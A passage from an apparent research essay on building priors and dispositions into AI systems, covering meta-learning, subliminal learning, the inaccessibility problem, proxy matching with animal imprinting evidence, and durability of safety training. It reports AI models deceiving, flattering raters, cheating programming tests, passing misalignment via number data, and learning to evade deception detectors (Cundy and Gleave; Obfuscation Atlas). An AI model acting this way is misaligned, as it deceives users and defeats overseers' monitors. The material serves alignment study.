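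The finished network could learn new formal languages from a few examples, about as well as a Bayesian learner by McCoy and Griffiths's measure. It could also train on ordinary English, which is far too complicated for the Bayesian model, and it handled recursion in English (phrases nested inside phrases) better than a standard network did. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

An acquired preference for simplicity may not be why the network learned faster. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, built a set of 5,000 languages and meta-trained some networks mostly on simple ones and others mostly on complex ones. Both groups learned new languages equally well, but the group trained mostly on complex languages should have done worse if the networks had absorbed the preference in their training set.

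Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained networks on a single language, swapping its symbols around between rounds. This worked as well as or better than meta-training on all 5,000 languages, provided that the single language required something like counting, as AⁿBⁿCⁿ does. Languages that a network can handle without counting, such as the one made up of a, aa, aaa and so on, helped little. The researchers concluded that meta-learning had given the networks a useful mechanism, probably a counter. As a check, they repeated the experiment with a type of recurrent network that cannot count in this way, and meta-training did not help. They did not look inside the networks for a counter.

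*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network's starting weights are not a prior. In a Bayesian learner, the prior counts against improbable hypotheses throughout learning, while McCoy and Griffiths's network minimizes only its error on the examples once training begins. McCoy and Griffiths also trained it on each small set of examples for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued to more than 50 passes, its error on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with many possible strings.

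McCoy and Griffiths scored the network on the 25 most frequent strings of each language, many of which it had seen in training. Well and colleagues tested longer ones. After training on 1,000 strings of AⁿBⁿ with n no higher than 16, the network got a perfect score on the frequent strings. It ended strings in the right place up to n = 38, more than twice the length it had seen, but ended longer ones too early. With 100,000 training strings, it still reached only n = 45. The network had generalized but had not learned the rule, since a Bayesian learner that has found the rule can continue it for any n.

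In these results, tasks chosen to convey one preference instead gave the network a capability that worked equally well whichever preference the tasks had. A designer who wants to meta-learn a disposition could face the same problem. Tasks that reward honesty, for example, might teach a network only to model what people believe, which is just as useful for deceiving them.

### Abstract data before language

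A simpler way to get useful starting weights is to train a network on artificial sequences before training it on language. Goodale and colleagues suggest that this may work because the mechanisms learned in the first stage transfer to the second. They cite two studies by Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky, from 2020 and 2023, in which training first on formal languages or music helped a network learn a human language.

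In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a model with a billion parameters. They trained it briefly on strings of nested brackets, then on about 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. It predicted text as accurately as a model trained without the brackets, while using 33% fewer tokens in total. Some attention heads, the components that move information between words, developed during the bracket training and remained important for grammar afterward. This is more direct evidence that mechanisms transfer than Goodale and colleagues had.

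*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang et al., 2026) reported that training on balanced brackets raised a model's accuracy at finding one item in a long input from 10% to 98%. Matching a closing bracket to its opening bracket also requires finding an earlier item, so the two tasks plausibly rely on similar circuits.

A short program can generate unlimited strings of brackets, so abstract pretraining is one of the few ways a designer can specify a prior for a language model briefly and without human text. So far it has improved memory, grammar and efficiency. Bracket strings contain nothing about people, so it is hard to see how training on them could favor honest over dishonest behavior.

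### Subliminal learning

Surprising evidence about starting weights comes from subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, describe an experiment on it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers and discarded any output that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. This training raised the rate at which the student named the owl as its favorite animal from 12% to more than 60%.

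The effect extends from animal preferences to misalignment. The researchers trained a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, then had it generate number sequences and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. Training on the misaligned teacher's filtered solutions to math problems had a similar effect. But GPT-4.1 nano's preferences did not change when the owl teacher's numbers were included in its prompt instead of used for training.

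Most pairs of different models showed no reliable transfer. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If a teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step by the student toward the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot move it away from the teacher's new weights. The student also improves on the teacher's training objective, except in the special case where the two steps are at right angles.

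A network with two weights shows why. Suppose its preference for owls is w₁ and its output on number tasks is w₁ + w₂. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0). Training raises the teacher's preference for owls to 1 by moving its weights to (1, 0), which also raises its number output to 1. The student is then trained only to match that number output. Both weights affect the output equally, so both rise equally, and the student ends at (0.5, 0.5), with half the teacher's preference for owls.

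Students with other starting weights react differently to the same data:

| Student's starting weights | Number output before training | Weights after matching an output of 1 | Change in interest in owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), same as the teacher | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | (3, −2) | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | 2 | (−1.5, 2.5) | −0.5 |

All three students end up matching the teacher's number perfectly. Many pairs of weights do this, and the starting point determines which pair a student reaches. Large networks also have many combinations of weights that fit their training data equally well, so the starting point can affect a network's final behavior even after long training. This was impossible in the example with one weight and one right answer per task.

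### How much the shared start matters

Later studies have found both wider and narrower limits to the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with some low-rank adapters. In one case, a Qwen model's rate of choosing wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter but only to 10.3% with a rank-512 one. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt, as the 50.4% rate fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction that the model had seen in training.

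Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, so transfer does not require adapters. They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights. The table covers only students that scored higher than every control. It gives the median increase, in percentage points, in their probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal.

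| What teacher and student had in common | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 35.3 | 9.6 |
| Random weights before pretraining | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data (in Pythia, also its order) | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Different random weights and different data or data order | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Sharing a complete pretrained model matters most in both families. Sharing the random weights from before pretraining helps in Pythia but gives no clear advantage in OLMo. Transfer between Pythia checkpoints was also weak early in pretraining and rose sharply later. The links between numbers and animals therefore seem to form largely during pretraining. Students that were copies of the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word.

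Part of the disagreement may come from where a network carries the signal. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that shared starting weights matter when the signal lies in the body of the network, but much less when it lies in an output layer that both models have in common. Abilities can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests, but a student built on a different model, Nemotron, did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

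It is unclear whether the students acquire preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls more often may like owls, or the concept may just be more active in it. Nief and colleagues found that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose wolverines, which looks more like a loose association than a considered preference. The misaligned answers that Cloud and colleagues recorded are better evidence that a broad disposition can pass between models.

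In these experiments, the teacher supplied the preference for owls, and the student's starting weights determined whether numbers would convey it. In principle, a designer with precise control over the starting weights could determine what a network learns from ambiguous data, but nobody knows how to choose weights for this purpose. The links that make subliminal learning possible arose by accident, and researchers found them by observing the students' behavior.

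### Whether meta-learning only moves the problem

A critic could object that all of these methods still learn from data. The evolved digit network came from millions of evaluations on labeled images, and McCoy and Griffiths's starting weights came from 25,000 rounds of training. Someone had to choose the images and languages. A developer who meta-learns honesty would still have the difficult job of specifying it, through the choice of tasks and scoring instead of the training data.

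The outer loop can make an error in the tasks harder to notice. For example, a network might be trained on 100 tasks in which it answers questions and a human rater scores the answers. The rater knows the truth in 95 tasks and is mistaken in 5. Starting weights from which the network quickly learns to tell the truth earn 95 points, while weights from which it quickly learns to agree with the rater earn 100, so the outer loop selects the latter. The resulting network is primed to agree with whoever trains it next, and someone inspecting its starting weights would not see this.

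The objection is right about where the prior comes from, but moving the problem can still make it easier. McCoy and Griffiths knew the correct rule for every language because they had generated the languages. A developer could likewise generate games in which one player sees a hidden card and has to report it to another, so that a program can check every report without the errors a human rater might make. The developer would then have to show that honesty about cards carries over to conversations with people, and Goodale and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the preference that carries over would be the intended one.

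Evolution moved the problem too. Selection rewarded reproduction, and it produced animals that deceive one another as well as animals that cooperate.

### Zador's forecast

These methods would matter less if training on data were enough. Zador argued in 2019 that it would not be. He judged that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and he doubted that scaling up current methods would produce the competence of a mouse or even a spider. He listed building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher as things no machine could do.

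He underestimated how much scaling would improve language and reasoning. By 2026, networks that started from random weights and learned from enormous datasets could write complex software and prove theorems that had been open for decades. Trained networks have also begun to perform the physical tasks he gave as examples. In 2025 the robotics company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, controlled by a trained network. One video does not show that the robot has the all-round competence of a mouse, but it is evidence against the idea that such tasks need innate wiring.

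Zador's explanation of animal behavior has held up better than his forecast about machines. Goodale and colleagues estimate that a child hears five to six orders of magnitude less language than a modern language model needs. Machines reached many of the same abilities with data that no animal could collect, so their success does not show that animals manage without strong priors. For engineers, the main reason to build in capabilities is now to reduce the cost of training. The savings from bracket strings suggest that priors are worth having where data are scarce or expensive.

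The case for building in dispositions is different from the case for building in capabilities, because more data correct failures of capability more reliably than failures of disposition. Faulty code crashes, and further training can use that signal. But when a model tells raters what they want to hear, they approve, and further training on their approval strengthens the habit. A very capable model can fit its training data almost perfectly and may still not be honest where nobody can check. Scaling has not settled whether data alone can solve this problem. Subliminal learning is one reason for doubt, since a developer can read every line of a dataset and miss what a model will learn from it.

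## Connecting a built-in drive to concepts learned later

A built-in reward could keep shaping a system regardless of what its training data convey, but only if the reward responds to something the system represents. A drive to be honest, for example, needs a signal for honesty. But the system forms its concept of honesty during training, in a part of the network that nobody can identify beforehand, so a designer can't connect the drive to it at the start. This inaccessibility problem also applies to genomes, since people care about family, fairness and reputation without being born with neurons that represent them.

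### Turner's argument

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner set out the problem in 2022. He imagined a designer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will probably learn a concept of trees much like ours, but before training the designer cannot write code that finds this concept and reads off how many trees the system believes there are. Turner argued that a genome is in the same position with regard to, say, the fear of death:

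1. To make people fear death directly, a genome would have to specify a circuit that is active when a person thinks about death and inactive otherwise.
2. That circuit would have to connect to the neurons that represent death and respond to the particular way they represent it.
3. People learn the idea of death, probably in the cortex, where much of the fine wiring starts out random. Which neurons represent it, and how, depends on each person's experience.
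4. The genome therefore cannot specify the connection in advance.

By contrast, the cells that carry signals out of the retina are in much the same place in everyone, so genes can connect them to a crude detector for cute faces and connect that detector to a reward.

By the same reasoning, a genome cannot directly detect that someone is thinking about their family, suspects a swindle or is considering cheating on a partner. It shapes every concept a person forms, but only indirectly, as training code shapes the concepts in a network. The programmer who wrote that code still can't point to the network's concept of a tree.

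Turner concluded that at least one of three things must be true: evolution found a way around the problem that engineers could also use, evolution found a way around it that they cannot copy, or genomes have no direct access to most such concepts. He favors the third. He thinks the first or third would be very important for AI alignment. If engineers could use evolution's approach, a working method would exist. If genomes have no direct access to most such concepts, people would come to care about one another through simple rewards and learning, without any circuit that locates the relevant concepts.

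One objection is that learned concepts might form in predictable places. The visual cortex detects edges in one area and shapes in another, so the concept of a person may usually form at a certain position relative to these. Turner replied that the brains of people born blind are organized very differently. A circuit connected to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does, so either no such circuit exists or it is not what makes people care.

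Brain scans suggest that blind people's brains differ less from sighted people's than this argument assumes. In 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues had people blind from birth explore 3D-printed faces with their hands. Touching the faces activated roughly the same brain area that responds when sighted people see faces. Some areas related to people are therefore in predictable places even without vision. But such an area contains a vast number of neurons, and knowing its location does not reveal which of them represent a friend, or how.

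Turner first put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4%. After a conversation with another researcher, he gave about 8% to the broader claim that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought. He lowered this to 3% in August 2022, partly because of Lehrman's critique of instinct. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after he and several colleagues developed a way to control where an artificial network learns things. Lehrman's critique is a weak reason for the drop, because it concerns how behavior develops and leaves open whether genes can connect to learned concepts. The later rise has a better basis, though nobody has shown that brains use the same method.

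### Byrnes on grounding social instincts

Byrnes calls this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. The remark hurts, but you understand it only through learned concepts of Rita, politics and grammar. Byrnes locates innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain no such concepts, so he has to explain how the insult can trigger those drives. If the brain learns the connection, it needs some signal that indicates when the connection is right.

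Byrnes's fullest answer is *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026, first posted in 2024). It begins with crude detectors in the brainstem, such as one for the movement of a skittering spider. When this detector fires, it produces a fearful reaction and trains a predictor to learn which concepts in the cortex tend to accompany that reaction. Later, hearing that there is a spider behind you can activate the predictor and produce the fear, even though you can't see the spider. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains that the prediction has to affect the reward itself, because if only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes.

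The predictor could also learn the wrong association, such as a fear of Taylor Swift in someone who was daydreaming about her when a spider appeared. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem first forces attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns from whatever the person is thinking about after that. In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he accepts that someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike would then learn a slight fear of exercise bikes. He expects this fear to be too weak to notice after one encounter and to fade as the person sees other exercise bikes without spiders.

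Other people's feelings are a harder case because no sense organ detects them. Byrnes suggests that the brain uses the concepts it has formed for its own feelings. In the case of pleasure, this would work as follows:

1. A child notices that feeling pleasure goes with smiling, so the two concepts become linked.
2. While the child is paying attention to their own feelings, a predictor learns that an active concept of pleasure means the child is feeling pleasure.
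3. When the child notices another person, innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking turn on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.) For a fraction of a second, the flag draws attention away from the child's own bodily feelings.
4. If the other person is smiling, the smile activates the concept of pleasure, which activates the predictor. Because the flag is on, the brainstem can treat the result as information about the other person.

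The predictor does not learn during the last step. If it did, the lack of pleasure in the child's own body would gradually train it to stop responding to other people's smiles.

A simple circuit could then turn this information into compassion or spite. The version in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* amounts roughly to

reward = friendship × importance × perceived pleasure.

Suppose a friend with an importance of 1 is in pain, a perceived pleasure of −1. Friendship is +1, so the reward is −1 and the friend's pain is unpleasant to see. If a friendly boss with an importance of 2 is in the same pain, the reward is −2. If an enemy with an importance of 1 is in pain, friendship is −1 and the reward is +1, which is schadenfreude. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be admired. It often becomes active during eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about you,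 so you learn to want them to be pleased with you, not just pleased in general.

Byrnes is confident about the crude detectors and the predictors but calls his specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified. Nobody has found the flag in a brain, but he suggests looking for it by locating an innate face detector and tracing its outputs. The account does fit some familiar mistakes, such as feeling sorry for teddy bears, which have faces, or losing sympathy for real people by looking away or coming to see them as enemies.

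### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, replied to Turner that evolution must have solved the inaccessibility problem many times, because otherwise learning would have been of little use to animals with innate drives. He calls the solution proxy matching. A crude innate circuit detects something that usually accompanies the target. For a chick, the target is its mother and the circuit detects a large moving object. During an early period of learning, the brain finds the learned circuit whose activity best matches the innate circuit's and connects the drive to it, and the learned circuit then takes over.

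Suppose a chick's brain compares 10 moments when the crude detector is active with 10 moments when it is not:

| What the learned circuit represents | Active with the detector on | Active with the detector off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 |
| Daylight | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 |
| Other chicks | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 |

The mother circuit has the largest difference, so the drive to follow becomes connected to it. The mother may have been sitting still at the two moments when only her circuit was active, and the new connection lets the chick respond to her then too. The innate detector only has to distinguish the mother from the other things the chick is learning about, so it doesn't need to describe her. If a farmer's boots had been the main moving object, the same procedure would have connected the drive to the boots.

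Cannell also applied the idea to people. Jealousy, for example, might need two steps. Attraction would first fix attention on one person, and innate detectors for smiles, gazes and tone of voice would then help to recognize when that person is attracted to someone else.

Turner objected that imprinting is not an example of the problem, because the chick can see its mother. He could not think of a crude detector that would reliably pick out an idea such as "this person is cheating me". Cannell answered that the method's reliability depends on how normal the early environment is, and that its errors are evidence for it. For instance, people get angry at inanimate objects, which we would expect if a crude detector had helped to set up anger at wrongdoers. Such errors are suggestive, but a general tendency to overreact would also produce them.

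Another participant in the discussion suggested using stored examples. If a genome could encode a few rough pictures of trees, the brain could later connect a drive to whichever neurons responded most strongly to them. The pictures would not have to define a tree exactly, because the brain would learn the boundaries of the concept. The same participant doubted that this would still work for an AI system much more capable than people, since its concepts might not correspond to ours.

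### Signals from the body

Another reply is that evolution could attach the newer parts of the brain to older control systems that already contained goals. Animals regulated hunger, temperature and reproduction long before any of them had a cortex. The cortex receives signals about the state of the body and learns to predict them. When a person sees a stranger with a knife, their heart rate and stress hormones rise, and the learned concept of an armed stranger becomes linked to a state that the body already works to avoid. On this view, the cortex builds the concept of danger partly to predict the body's state, so nothing has to search the cortex for that concept.

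Turner agreed that he should have discussed this possibility but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. The explanation works best for drives with a clear bodily state, such as hunger and fear. Love of family is a less clear case, and honesty has no bodily state of its own, although shame at being caught in a lie may have one. An AI system without a body would have no such signals unless its designer created them.

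### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to the argument on different grounds. He pointed out that many values, including political and religious ones, are heritable, and took this as evidence that genes supply more than a few simple rewards. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average heritability of 49%. He put the heritability of political values at about 40%.

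Heritability measures how much of the variation between people goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

A heritability estimate does not show how genes have their effect. Suppose that children who are good at basketball come to love it, and that height accounts for 49% of the variation in how much people like the game. If 80% of the variation in height is genetic, the heritability of liking basketball will be at least 0.49 × 0.8 ≈ 0.39, which is about the figure Miller gives for political values, even though no gene in this example contains any information about basketball. Genes might similarly influence political views through anxiety, curiosity or a taste for order.

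A trait can have low heritability even when genes specify it closely. Genes specify five fingers on each hand, but much of the variation in how many fingers adults have comes from accidents. Twin studies also usually compare people within one culture, so they reveal little about how much the culture as a whole contributes to everyone's values.

Miller also argued that if genes could not specify a complex value, they could not specify a heart either. But the embryo's own chemistry determines where a heart develops, whereas which neurons represent a political idea depends on what a person has read and heard. A defender of Turner's argument replied that the argument concerns how genes influence values, not how strongly, and guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait. A gene variant that altered only how people think about power would be much better evidence for direct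 coding, but finding one would be surprising because most variants affect several traits.

### Imprinting in chicks

Young animals offer a better test of proxy matching because researchers can control what the animals see. In the 1950s the psychologist Eckhard Hess let mallard ducklings follow a moving decoy at different ages and found that those that followed it 13 to 16 hours after hatching formed the strongest attachments. Byrnes, who says he has not read the literature deeply, uses this window in his sketch of imprinting, in which a crude detector trains a "mommy" predictor during those hours and the predictor then stays fixed. Later work suggests that the window is less rigid than his sketch implies, since chicks kept in the dark can imprint later than usual.

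Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn (1985) showed that chicks have a built-in preference as well as an ability to learn. They hatched domestic chicks in darkness, then showed some of them a rotating stuffed junglefowl (the wild ancestor of the chicken) and others a rotating red box. They later let the chicks choose between the two. Between two hours and a day after training, the chicks' preferences shifted toward the fowl, whichever object they had seen. Even chicks that had seen neither object came to prefer the fowl.

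The innate preference is crude. In a 1988 study, Johnson and Horn found that a fowl with its parts rearranged attracted chicks as long as its head and neck were intact, and that the head of a duck or a polecat worked as well as a hen's. Vallortigara and colleagues (2005) used films in which points of light marked an animal's moving joints. Chicks that had never seen anything before approached a hen's walking pattern more than random motion, but did not prefer it to a cat's. Polecats and cats eat chicks, so a detector that responds to them can only be useful because the first animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother.

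Horn and colleagues also found that the preference and the learning depend on different parts of the brain. Chicks with damage to a region now called the intermediate medial mesopallium could not remember a red box they had been trained on, but they still preferred a fowl to a box. In another experiment, chicks with this damage could not tell the fowl they had seen during training from a different one. Proxy matching predicts these results if an innate circuit picks out a kind of thing and a separate circuit learns the individual. The experiments do not show how the innate circuit guides the other. It might train that circuit directly, or it might only keep the chick looking at its mother while that circuit learns to recognize her through ordinary learning.

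### Faces and snakes

Human babies show a similar division. Carolyn Goren and colleagues (1975) moved head-shaped boards in front of 40 newborns, typically nine minutes old. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than a drawing with the same features scrambled or a blank board. Johnson and colleagues repeated the finding in 1991 and saw this tracking decline in the second month.

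John Morton and Johnson proposed in the same year that newborns have an innate mechanism that directs their gaze toward faces. By doing so, it supplies a separate learning system in the cortex with the right examples. Their proposal was close to what Cannell called proxy matching three decades later. But the innate mechanism may not be specific to faces. Francesca Simion, Chiara Turati and colleagues found that newborns prefer many patterns with more elements in the upper half, even ones that do not look like faces.

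Yoichi Sugita (2008) raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months with caregivers who wore masks, so the monkeys saw no faces. They still preferred pictures of faces to objects, and could tell apart individual humans as well as individual monkeys. He then let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. Afterward, they could easily tell apart individuals only of the species they had seen, so experience had turned a broad preference into a skill specific to that species. However, the monkeys that Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues raised without faces looked more at hands instead, so the strength of the original preference is still uncertain.

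Fear of snakes shows how an innate bias can affect which associations an animal learns. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories usually show little fear of snakes. Susan Mineka and colleagues (1984) let six of them watch their wild-born parents react to snakes with terror, and five acquired a strong fear that was still present three months later. Michael Cook and Mineka (1989) then edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to different objects. Monkeys that watched the tapes learned to fear toy snakes and a toy crocodile, but not artificial flowers or a toy rabbit. In a later experiment, monkeys learned equally well from snakes and flowers when the reward was food, so a failure to notice the flowers does not explain the difference in fear.

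The brain may have a suitable detector below the cortex. Quan Van Le and colleagues (2013) recorded from the pulvinar, a relay for visual signals, in two monkeys with no known experience of snakes. About 40% of the 91 neurons they tested responded more strongly to pictures of snakes than to faces, hands or shapes. Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue found in 2009 that human babies did not seem afraid of films of snakes but looked at them longer while hearing a frightened voice. Both species seem to inherit a readiness to connect snakes with someone else's fear, which is easier to specify than a full fear of snakes.

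The errors in these cases are all of one kind, in which the drive attaches to something that resembles the target in the ways the crude detector can register:

| Drive | What triggers the innate bias | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Following a mother | Movement, a head and neck | Chicks follow a box or a person |
| Looking at faces | A pattern with more in its upper half | Babies look at patterns that are not faces |
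| Fearing snakes | Snakelike shapes, with another animal's fear | Monkeys fear toy snakes |
| Avoiding sex with siblings | Growing up together | People lose interest in unrelated childhood companions |

The evidence for the last row comes mainly from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups. In the 1970s Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people raised this way and found only 14 between members of the same group. None of those couples had spent all of their first six years together. Social pressure may explain part of this, but this is one of the few cases in which people seem to use a simple cue, growing up together, to identify something as abstract as kinship.

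The animal evidence supports proxy matching for targets that an animal can see or hear, but it gives much less support when the targets are ideas like fairness or honesty, which Turner had in mind.

### Inspecting a trained network

Unlike a genome, a designer can stop training, run the network on thousands of labeled examples and find which activations go with a concept. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a simple deception detector on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. In their tests, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. They still judged it too unreliable to use as a defense, partly because it sometimes responded to text about deception when the model was not deceiving anyone.

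Connecting a reward to such a detector is harder than building one, because training then favors any behavior that gets past it. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) tested this by giving a detector's verdicts to simulated raters, who preferred undetected lies but penalized detected ones. With one common form of reinforcement learning, models could learn to evade the detector and deceived in over 85% of cases. They became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if training kept them close enough to the original model. A method that learned from a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

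*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports a similar problem in programming tasks where a model could cheat by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The model's internal representations shifted during reinforcement learning, which made the detector less reliable even when the model wasn't penalized for triggering it. With a penalty, some models learned to add justifications for cheating that kept the detector from flagging it. A strong penalty combined with tight limits on how far the model could change produced honest behavior. The shift in representations is another case of the inaccessibility problem, because a concept can move after the designer has located it.

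### Choosing where a concept forms

A designer can also try to decide in advance where a concept will form. Alex Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, including Turner, introduced gradient routing for this purpose in 2024. Ordinary training lets every example change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask that depends on the example:

change in weight = −(step size) × (mask) × (gradient)

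If the mask is 0 for a given weight and example, the example cannot change that weight. The researchers used masks to make one half of a small network's middle layer encode the digits 0 to 4 and the other half encode 5 to 9. In a language model, they directed learning about the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. That number also became linked to related words they had not labeled, which matters because nobody could label every example of an abstract concept.

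In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used a related method to confine knowledge of biology to certain weights in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted those weights, restoring the knowledge took about seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of removing knowledge from a trained model. The method also worked well when some labels were wrong. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and removing knowledge does not require connecting it to a drive.

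*Sparse Concept Anchoring* (2025) describes another approach, which adds a penalty for labeled examples that lie far from a chosen direction:

total error = task error + λ × (distance from the chosen direction)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Labels for fewer than 0.1% of examples were enough to place a concept where the designer wanted it, while the positions of the other concepts were left to training. The designer could then suppress or delete that concept with little effect on unrelated ones. The experiments used small networks that compress and reconstruct simple data such as colors. "Red" can be defined precisely in terms of the input, so it is much easier to label than honesty.

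No one appears to have published an experiment that fixes the location of a social concept before training and attaches a lasting drive to it. This would be a natural next step, since a known location would give a built-in reward something fixed to connect to, as the retina does for a genome.

Cannell's own proposal for AI relies more on proxy matching. *Blog post review* (2022) discusses his essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, in which "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Designers would develop and test such systems in simulated worlds, where they can read how the characters are doing directly from the simulator. They have no equivalent source in the real world. A critic asked what the crude detector would be outside the simulation, and whether anyone today could write code that detects human empowerment or happiness on an ordinary street.

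Byrnes considers copying human social drives more closely in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He would include rewards for other people's pleasure and approval but not for an enemy's suffering. One of his main worries is that the system, like a chick imprinting on the wrong object, would end up with the wrong "moral circle". If its detectors missed people, it could be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. If they responded too broadly, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

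Gradient routing and anchoring do not remove this risk, because the labels serve the same function as the crude detector. If every answer a developer labels as honest is also one that people wanted to hear, the concept that forms at the chosen location could be "what people want to hear", and a drive connected there would reward flattery. To prevent this, the developer would need examples in which the truth is unwelcome, labeled by someone who knows the truth.

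## Whether built-in dispositions last

Even if a designer connects a drive to a genuine concept of honesty, the disposition may not last. Later training can weaken it, and the system may meet situations that its built-in detectors never had to handle. If one short description generates many systems, some may also turn out differently from the rest. A developer can test for each of these problems:

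| What changes | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The system trains further | The gap between systems with and without the prior, after both get the same later training | The gap closes or reverses |
| Conditions change | How the system responds to things that resemble the target only in what the detector registers | It prefers an exaggerated substitute to the real thing |
| The description generates many copies | The score of the worst copy | Some copies fail although the average passes |

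### Further training

If a prior exists only in the starting weights, nothing restores it after later training changes it. Suppose a single weight, w, sets how strongly a system tends to be honest. It starts at 1, and each step of later training shrinks it by 1%. After 100 steps w is 0.37, and after 500 it is below 0.01. But if the later training has no bearing on honesty, w stays at 1 however long the training lasts.

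Most of the evidence on how strongly later training affects existing dispositions comes from language models. Their dispositions come from data rather than a compressed prior, but they are also stored in weights that later training can change.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that models with and without safety training differed mainly in their probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Much of the safety training therefore seems to have taught the model how to begin an answer. Fine-tuning also changes the probabilities of the opening tokens most,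 which may explain why even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

Safety training can have a deeper effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged curriculum roughly tripled the total effect, and that much of the gain came well after the opening of the response. Several groups are also developing training methods that make safe behavior more resistant to fine-tuning.

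Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a more general reason for fragility, which they call elasticity. When something disturbs a model, they argue, it tends to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. If D₁ and D₂ are the sizes of two datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how far the model's behavior moves away from each, then roughly

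D₁ × Δ₁ = D₂ × Δ₂.

If a model had 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 2 billion of safety training, a disturbance would move it 1,000 times further from its safety training than from its pretraining. The derivation assumes the model learns all its data together, but real models learn in stages.

Ji and colleagues tested this in two ways. They saved snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones and vice versa. Imitating an earlier snapshot was easier in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. The error was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward for one model, and 0.2320 and 0.2327 for another. They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster before leveling off. This effect was stronger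 in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

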